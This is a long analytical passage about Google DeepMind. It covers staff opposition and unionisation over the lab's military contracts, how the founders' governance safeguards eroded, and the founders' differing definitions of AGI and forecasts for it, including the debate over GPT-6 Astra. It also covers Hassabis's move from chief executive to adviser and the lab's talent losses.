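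Google still turns down some military work. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal is evidence that ethical objections can influence Google's decisions, but the choice was Google's, and it could choose differently next time. DeepMind's founders had wanted a restriction that did not depend on the owner's agreement.

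### Staff try to regain a say

The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Several employees later said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

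A similar protest had changed Google's mind in 2018, but this one did not, and some staff in Britain turned to employment law. In May 2026 they launched a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the company to recognise two existing unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite.

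Early reports said that 98 per cent had voted in favour. Computer Weekly specifies that this was 98 per cent of CWU members at DeepMind, who had presumably joined because they wanted a union. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the lab as saying that there had been "no vote to unionise" at that stage. Neither statement shows how many other employees support the campaign.

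The company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to supporters and opponents of a union.

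By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of people the union would represent in London at about 1,200, although Bot Mutiny puts it at roughly 1,000. The organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, particularly work on technology that would let armies automate killing. Much of their original concern was about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza.

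Winning the ballot would not give them the right to refuse military projects, because Google would have to agree to that. The request that Google DeepMind turned down in May was for collective bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), and British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union only on those subjects. Still, a union could organise people whom Google would find hard to replace, giving it influence similar to what Hassabis had in the years of Project Mario.

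### A trade, or safeguards that never worked?

One explanation is that the founders traded control for computing power. Modern AI systems turned out to need far more of it than a small company could buy, so anyone who wanted to build AGI needed a very rich partner. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2019 it too was relying on a rich partner, Microsoft, for money and data centres. On this view DeepMind got good terms, because it had nine years of well-funded and mostly undisturbed research, during which it produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

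But Google's ownership never guaranteed DeepMind all the computing power it wanted. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, many DeepMind researchers were frustrated in 2026 by limited access to Google's own AI chips, while Google's cloud business sold the same chips to rivals such as Anthropic. Google chose how to divide the chips and had good commercial reasons to sell some.

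The other explanation is that the safeguards were never enforceable. The founders' behaviour suggests they doubted them, since they would have had less reason to spend years asking for a nonprofit structure if they already had firm legal control over AGI. The military condition is the best available test because the situation it covered actually arose, and the 2014 terms did not prevent Google from changing its policy and signing the Pentagon agreement. The AGI clause has not been tested in this way, so the Ethics Board might have had real power when needed. That seems unlikely after 2021, when Google refused to let anyone else control the technology and assigned its own executives to review it.

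The idea of a trade therefore explains the history of DeepMind's research and finances quite well, but not what happened to military use and the ownership of AGI, because the founders thought they had kept some control over both.

A nonprofit structure might not have protected DeepMind's founders either. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the independence that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but could not use it against the wishes of the employees and Microsoft.

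Hassabis defended the sale to Google in a 2024 documentary, saying that DeepMind could still "run independently, in London" and do "pure research" without having to deal with products. This fairly describes the years before the merger. But several people familiar with Project Mario told Reuters that he had pursued it because he believed only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could ensure that AI was developed responsibly. He has since argued that DeepMind is now only one of several labs in the race. This gives him a reason to stay at Google without that separation, but it does not reduce the control Google's shareholders would have over any AGI the lab built.

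## What each founder means by AGI, and how near each thinks it is

DeepMind's ethics agreement with Google depended on somebody recognising AGI, and the three founders have different criteria for it. Legg would call a machine AGI if it could do any mental task that ordinary people can. Hassabis would also require that it could have made Einstein's discoveries. Suleyman prefers to ask whether an AI could run a small business with hardly any supervision. These differences became harder to ignore in September 2026, when senior people at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived.

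### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg's idea of general intelligence began as a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered and took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

The formula describes an agent that takes turns with an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and gets a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time. The symbols mean the following:

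- π (pi) is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
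- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted scores.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

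Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets 0.5 overall. A generalist that scores 0.8 in all three gets 0.8 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 0.7, so it ranks higher even though the specialist beats it in the simplest environment. Legg and Hutter made the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It played superbly, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight. Deep Blue could do nothing in any other environment, so its universal intelligence was very low.

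Nobody can calculate a real agent's score. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, and no general method can tell which of the shorter programs will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they wanted a definition, and thought practical tests could approximate it. Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by running simple learning programs in a random sample of environments.

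A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A computer with chess built in could describe the game in one short instruction. Legg and Hutter called the chosen computer the reference machine. Switching to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but even ten extra bits would change a weight about a thousandfold.

The choice of reference machine can change which agent scores higher. A weaker generalist that scores 0.5 in each of the three toy environments gets about 0.44 overall, below the specialist's 0.5. On a different reference machine, the specialist's environment might be the most complex rather than the simplest. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125, below the generalist's, though neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they admitted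 that nobody had found an elegant way to make it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports connecting intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because, if two explanations fit the data equally well, the data can't show that the simpler one is true. The formula also gives hardly any weight to complicated environments such as hospitals or law firms.

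### Legg's scale from minimal AGI to superintelligence

Legg later came to see the reference machine as something people have to choose. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him how he would measure progress. Legg answered that the natural choice was human intelligence in the sort of environment humans live in, because people know that this kind of intelligence is possible and powerful, and that a machine with it would transform the economy. In 2007 he and Hutter had avoided treating humans as the standard, and weren't sure that people would do very well on their measure.

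He now uses a three-point scale, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports from an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond that.

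Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. Researchers first give the system a very broad set of tests on which they know how well people do. If it matches people on all of them, teams with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for anything that people can typically do and it can't. If they find nothing, Legg would say that "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI".

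The new test is stricter than the formula in one respect. Υ is a weighted sum, so an agent can make up for a bad failure in one environment by doing well in others. A machine fails the new test if it has a single clear gap, however good it is at mathematics. The second stage also prevents a developer from passing by training its model on a known list of questions. But the result depends on how hard people look for gaps, and companies seldom give outsiders that much access to their best models.

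The gap Legg described in most detail to Patel was episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and still know it the next day. A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it is currently working on, and it absorbs general patterns slowly during training. Legg compared the context window to a person's working memory and the trained network to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The models he was discussing had nothing in between to do what the hippocampus does in people. He thought fixing this would require changing the models' design, not just making them larger, but he saw no "big blockers".

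### Hassabis's stricter standard

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his forecasts. This is close to Legg's full AGI, which includes what the most gifted people have done as well as what most people do every day.

Frontier Voices' *Demis Hassabis*, a profile that an AI generated from his archived statements, lists three abilities he considers missing:

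- continual learning, because developers freeze a model's network when they release it
- coherent planning over years instead of minutes
- consistency, because a model may win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then fail at elementary arithmetic when someone rephrases the question

Hassabis calls such systems "jagged intelligences". He also told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". This is largely the same gap as the lack of episodic memory that Legg describes.

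His best-known test concerns originality. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) describes a version in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed by 1915. In the version described in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the cutoff is 1901 and the system must work out what Einstein published in 1905 on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, the random motion of small particles and the equation E = mc². The 1905 version is a slightly better test of breadth because it covers more subjects, while the 1915 version requires one much longer chain of reasoning.

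Neither version can be given to an existing model, because every existing model was trained on text about relativity. A developer would have to train a new model on old books and journals, which contain far less text than today's models are trained on, and make sure that the training data included no later physics. If the new model failed, the shortage of text might be the reason.

Nearly every human would also fail the Einstein test, yet nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence. Hassabis's definition addresses this objection because it covers the best that human minds can do, which includes Einstein's work. But the test alone is a poor way to establish generality, because a system that could rediscover relativity and do nothing else would be a specialist, like Deep Blue.

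### Suleyman's million dollars

Suleyman has been less interested in the exact point at which AI becomes AGI. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that an earlier stage mattered more. He called it artificial capable intelligence, or ACI, meaning AI that can achieve complex goals in the real world with very little oversight.

He proposed a test for it in *MIT Technology Review* the same year. A person gives the AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI has to find out what is selling, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a contract by email, write the listing, and improve the product and marketing as customers respond. People would still need to register the business and open a bank account. Suleyman expected an AI to do this with a few small human interventions within about a year,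 and probably on its own within three to five years (between 2026 and 2028).

The test measures what a system gets done, and an examiner can score it without a theory of intelligence. But making money depends partly on luck. One AI might choose a product that becomes fashionable while a more capable one loses everything, so a fair trial would need many attempts. The test also becomes harder as more sellers use similar AI and compete away the profits.

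In a December 2024 interview with *The Verge*, Suleyman described AGI as a general-purpose learning system that performs well in all the settings where people do, including physical work, whereas Hassabis and Legg define it by cognitive abilities alone. Suleyman's later goal at Microsoft is what he calls humanist superintelligence, very capable AI designed to stay controllable and to serve people.

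### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more directly that "AGI has arrived".

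Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. The society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test.

The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC-AGI-3 is about as close as any public benchmark comes to the idea behind Legg and Hutter's formula. Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It also does much of what Legg asked of a game-playing machine in 2011.

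Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a run where the testing software saved the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard software, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 62.7 per cent. The lower score may be unfair to Astra, since people remember their own reasoning without help, but the difference also shows how much its performance depends on the memory that engineers build around it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI.

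Legg replied to Brockman and Huang in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he thought it was too early to announce AGI. He accepted that organisations define the term differently, but argued that it wasn't clear Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He thought the models could do some impressive things but fell short of that.

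Results on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), support him. The benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Astra scored about 21 per cent, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Freelance projects are only one part of economically valuable work, but a system that could do most of that work should succeed on more than one project in five.

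The index is less relevant to Legg's own standard, minimal AGI, which requires only what people can typically do. A typical person can't produce professional animation or architectural drawings either. To show that Astra isn't minimal AGI, a critic would need to find ordinary things it can't do. One candidate is using everyday computer software, since Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for that skill. Another is learning a job over several weeks, as a new employee does. Legg's test has no final result until teams with full access have spent months searching for such failures, though he doesn't think Astra has passed.

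Astra is further from AGI by Hassabis's standard. The month after its release he was still predicting AGI in two to three years, so he evidently didn't count it. The best evidence against him is a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. OpenAI announced the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced it, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Very few people could do work of that quality. But Astra didn't find the proof, and mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, whereas Einstein had to discover which accepted idea about space and time was wrong before he had a problem to solve.

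Of the founders' standards for AGI, Astra comes closest to meeting Suleyman's, since it can research products, write listings, create images and correspond with suppliers. His standard doesn't require continual learning or a new idea about physics. The Remote Labor Index suggests Astra would often get something wrong in a long project, but a shop can recover from a bad listing, while a freelancer may not recover from a bad delivery. Astra might therefore pass the million-dollar test before it can do most freelance projects well.

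The three standards can't be ranked by difficulty. A future model might make the million dollars and still fail Legg's test because it doesn't retain what a colleague taught it last week. A model that just reached minimal AGI would probably fail Suleyman's test, because most people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

Everyone in this argument has something to gain. OpenAI sells Astra, Nvidia sells the chips such models need, and Legg and Hassabis work for a rival that would not like OpenAI to reach AGI first. Legg's position is easier to check because he has published a definition of AGI and a way to prove him wrong.

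### The forecasts

| Founder | When he made the forecast | What he expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | September 2026 | 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | 2028 |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | End of 2027 |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | AGI very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI in three to five years, give or take a year at most | About 2029 to 2031 |
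| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most white-collar computer tasks automated within 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 |

For well over a decade, Legg had put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and 凤凰网科技 reports that he repeated this estimate in the September interview. Ten weeks later he gave a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. The change may be larger than it looks, because "by 2028" can include that year, while "before 2028" left only 13 months.

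Hassabis has moved further. For years he had put AGI five to ten years away, according to 程. 澎湃新闻 traces how his forecasts changed during 2026, including the June forecast, which he made in a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university's business school (McDowell, 2026). In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*, "It's soon", and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala notes that other outlets report longer estimates from early in the year, so the exact path is uncertain. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that around August he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50 per cent. If so, either his expected date moved by a year or more within a few months, or "two to three years" is his hopeful case. He attached no probability to the October range, so it is harder to judge than Legg's numbers.

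The Decoder reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, and he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He therefore expects comparable machines two to six years earlier than Legg does, which is surprising because his definition of AGI is the stricter one. Legg's November forecast narrows the difference by about a year, if he still expects the same interval between minimal and full AGI.

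Hassabis has given few public reasons for his change of mind. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) connects it partly with progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. That would be weak evidence about AGI, because predicting how a molecule attaches to a protein is a specialised task. Legg told Patel in 2023 that projects like AlphaFold were "not really feeding into AGI". The general progress of language models is a better reason. In April Hassabis still described computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

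Agreement between forecasters doesn't help much either. Kanchwala mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. His range is similar to Hassabis's, but he gave it 21 months earlier and was describing something different.

### Eighteen months for white-collar work

Suleyman's forecast will be the first that can be checked. In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he predicted that most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The 18 months end in August 2027.

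Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly enough to make this less far-fetched than it sounded. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent in November 2026. That is still a minority, but Suleyman was talking about tasks, and each project consists of many tasks. If each project had ten steps that succeeded or failed independently, a model that got each step right 91.5 per cent of the time would complete only about 41 per cent of the projects. Real steps are not independent and nobody knows the right number of them, but the example shows how a model can do most of the tasks in a job and still fail more than half of the projects.

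The index also covers different work from the jobs Suleyman named. Many of its projects involve design, animation, architecture and data analysis, and it leaves out work that requires going back and forth with a client, which takes up much of lawyers' and project managers' time. But their documents are mostly text, which language models handle better than three-dimensional drawings.

The "fully automated" part of Suleyman's forecast looks least likely to come true on time. If an employer doesn't know which four projects out of ten a model will get right, a person has to check all ten. Full automation requires a model that is reliable enough to need no checking, or good enough at detecting its own mistakes to flag the work that needs checking. Hassabis lists this consistency among the abilities that AI still lacks. Companies would also have to reorganise their work and decide who is responsible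 for errors, which often takes longer than 18 months even when the technology is ready. By August 2027 AI may well be able to do most of the separate tasks in many office jobs, but that would fulfil only the weaker half of Suleyman's prediction.

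## Hassabis: from running the lab to advising it

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day on 5 August 2026, two months before he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. The timing was odd, because he had wanted to build AGI since before DeepMind existed. He said AGI had come so close that he needed time to concentrate on what would follow. Some of his staff thought Google wanted tighter control of the lab because its models had fallen behind.

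### The announcement

Staff in London got the news in two memos at the end of their working day. Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a division of labour. Pichai wrote that Google had to move faster on its models and help shape the future of AGI and science. He and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis give AGI his full attention. Hassabis told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, and had been "for a while".

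Kavukcuoglu took over the Gemini models, the lab's research and the Gemini app, whose team had joined Hassabis's lab only in October 2024, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. Hassabis would advise from DeepMind's new offices in London. DeepMind had not previously had a chair separate from its executives, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, so there is no precedent for what its chair can insist on.

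Kavukcuoglu was born in Turkey and earned his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He started DeepMind's deep learning team and led its work on DQN, which plays Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. In June 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He continued to report to Hassabis at the lab until August 2026, and has since reported only to Pichai.

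Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. In his memo, Pichai named one colleague who was leaving with Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, who had helped build much of Google's computing infrastructure. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* noted that the company's website listed two more founders: Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean. Another co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI in June. These departures left Kavukcuoglu as the only Gemini co-lead still at Google, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

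Discovery Loop wants AI to propose experiments, run them, read the results and start again, with thousands of these cycles running at once. It will begin with machine learning research and use its findings to improve its own systems. Dean said he left because outside a public company his team could make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). DeepMind's founders used to make a similar argument for independence, but Alphabet refused to let DeepMind go. This time, Alphabet invested in the new company, and Google agreed to supply its computing power for the first year. Discovery Loop had four people and no office, so Alphabet gave up much less by supporting its independence.

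A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were not connected. The timing gives this some support, since Dean's group had settled on their idea only weeks earlier, while Pichai and Hassabis had been talking for much longer. Alphabet's shares fell 4 to 5 per cent as investors reacted to both at once.

### Who makes four of the lab's main decisions

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have "final say on major decisions" for DeepMind (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). An adviser can still have a lot of influence without the authority to settle disagreements. The evidence for individual decisions is uneven.

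It is strongest for decisions about what to train, because Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing the Gemini models for more than a year before the reshuffle, according to five of Cai's sources. Hassabis had begun handing management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. The other person with influence is Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who holds no executive title. He has pressed the lab to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself without human help. At an event in June, Brin said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, but that Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

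Kavukcuoglu also has the best claim to decide when to release a model, because he now oversees both the people who train Gemini and those who put it into the app. One of Axios' sources said he had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. Google had been delaying its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because tests showed it still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding. It is less clear who would hold back a model that performed well but looked dangerous, and neither memo assigns anyone that job. Hassabis could have ordered a delay when he was chief executive, but now he can only recommend one.

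Kavukcuoglu has less control over computing power. DeepMind has to share Google's scarce AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with the company's consumer products and its cloud business. Kavukcuoglu can divide up the lab's share, but Pichai presumably sets its size, because no one below him has authority over all three groups. Senior people at Google Cloud expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to reduce their disputes with DeepMind over chips, one source told Cai. He was the lab's main contact with the cloud business even before he moved to California. If the disputes do become rarer, one reason may be that Kavukcuoglu is more willing than Hassabis to let paying customers have the chips.

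There is little public evidence about who controls hiring at DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, so senior research appointments are probably his decision, although Pichai chose Kavukcuoglu. Google has paid some staff large bonuses to stay. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told employees that several non-technical teams were moving from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Hassabis may still help with recruitment, because many scientists joined DeepMind to work with him.

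Distance also affects Hassabis's influence on all four decisions. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, about 6,000 miles from London. Cai dates Kavukcuoglu's move there to 2025, while The Straits Times dates it to 2026. Some leaders in London had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction before August, because Hassabis was less involved and Kavukcuoglu had left for headquarters.

### Did he choose to go?

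In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in Google's AI products, even the successful ones, but much livelier about Isomorphic Labs.

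Employees described a lab in trouble. Google's Gemini 3 had been the best model in the world only briefly, in November 2025. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the model had missed three deadlines by August. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told her that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

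Engineers traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google focused on protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals improved at coding. Coding ability turned out to matter well beyond writing software, because the same technology lets a model carry out long office tasks. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and covered both time zones.

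Google also planned up to $205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. This gave Google a reason to want its AI lab closer to the businesses that sell AI. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises a *Financial Times* report that drew on a dozen people familiar with Google and described the change as a fundamental reordering that moved power to California and strengthened Brin.

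Delayed models alone don't explain Hassabis's departure well, because Google promoted Kavukcuoglu, who was in charge of Gemini's development for at least part of the time when it fell behind in coding. Google may have thought that Kavukcuoglu had too little power. Two of Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, and giving one person the final say could help with the disagreements.

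Hassabis's preferences don't explain everything either. Google could have given him more time for science by appointing another chief executive of Google DeepMind, but it left the post empty, gave Kavukcuoglu the title of senior vice president and moved some teams into the parent company. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. This may be the same gradual, year-long change that Albergotti's sources described as Hassabis's own decision.

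*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis asked for more control after Gemini's image generator embarrassed Google in 2024, and got it. The Gemini app joined his lab that October, and Kavukcuoglu received his second job eight months later. Most likely, Hassabis willingly left a job he had been handing over in stages, and Google used the opportunity to bring the lab under closer control. The sources on both sides are anonymous. Albergotti's were close to Hassabis and may have wanted to protect his reputation, while Nolan's engineers knew the mood in the lab but probably weren't present when Hassabis and Pichai made the decision.

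The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argued that the news didn't mean much, since Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab in practice. That is largely true of Gemini. But Hassabis had sometimes used his position to work against projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue or helped it in the AI race, as Reuters reported in 2025. A chief executive who founded the lab and has a Nobel Prize can do that more easily than a senior vice president who reports to Pichai.

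### The departures in numbers

Dean's group left at the end of a difficult summer for the lab. In June, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move to OpenAI. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over Google's agreement with the Pentagon.

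Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, has tried to measure the trend. It uses public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and divides the number who join each lab by the number who leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the lab's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, so it is still growing. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

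A high ratio of hires to departures can come from fast growth as well as from loyal staff. Suppose two labs each lose 5 per cent of their people in a year. One grows from 1,000 people to 2,000, losing 50 and hiring 1,050, a ratio of 21 to 1. The other grows from 5,000 to 5,500, losing 250 and hiring 750, a ratio of 3 to 1. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022 and Google DeepMind's by 27 per cent, which must account for part of the difference in their ratios.

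The starting date may also exaggerate the fall. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in the second quarter of 2023, and if Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the ratio for that quarter would be unusually high. Zeki compiled the data in August 2026, so the last quarter of data was incomplete. The ratio also counts a junior engineer the same as a Nobel laureate and leaves out managers and executives.

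Zeki's other figures are better evidence that the lab has become less attractive. DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. The recruiting advantage Hassabis sought in London lasted much longer than he expected, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Suleyman's superintelligence team at Microsoft now compete for the same people. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

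Nolan also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and in systems that handle images and sound as well as text, because they made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners. These percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell. If 100 people left and 200 joined, about 19 specialists left and about 31 arrived. The lab gained specialists, although perhaps not equally experienced ones.

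Some researchers left for money, since Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before going public. Others disliked what the lab had become. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 DeepMind began delaying some papers about generative AI by six months to stop competitors from using its results. The delay is a serious drawback for scientists, whose reputations depend on publication.

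The AlphaFold team shows the change most clearly. Of the 29 authors Zeki counts on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. Over the year to July 2026, the lab also moved most of the original authors to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs. It has broken up the team behind its best example of AI solving a scientific problem, though it is still gaining people who apply machine learning to science.

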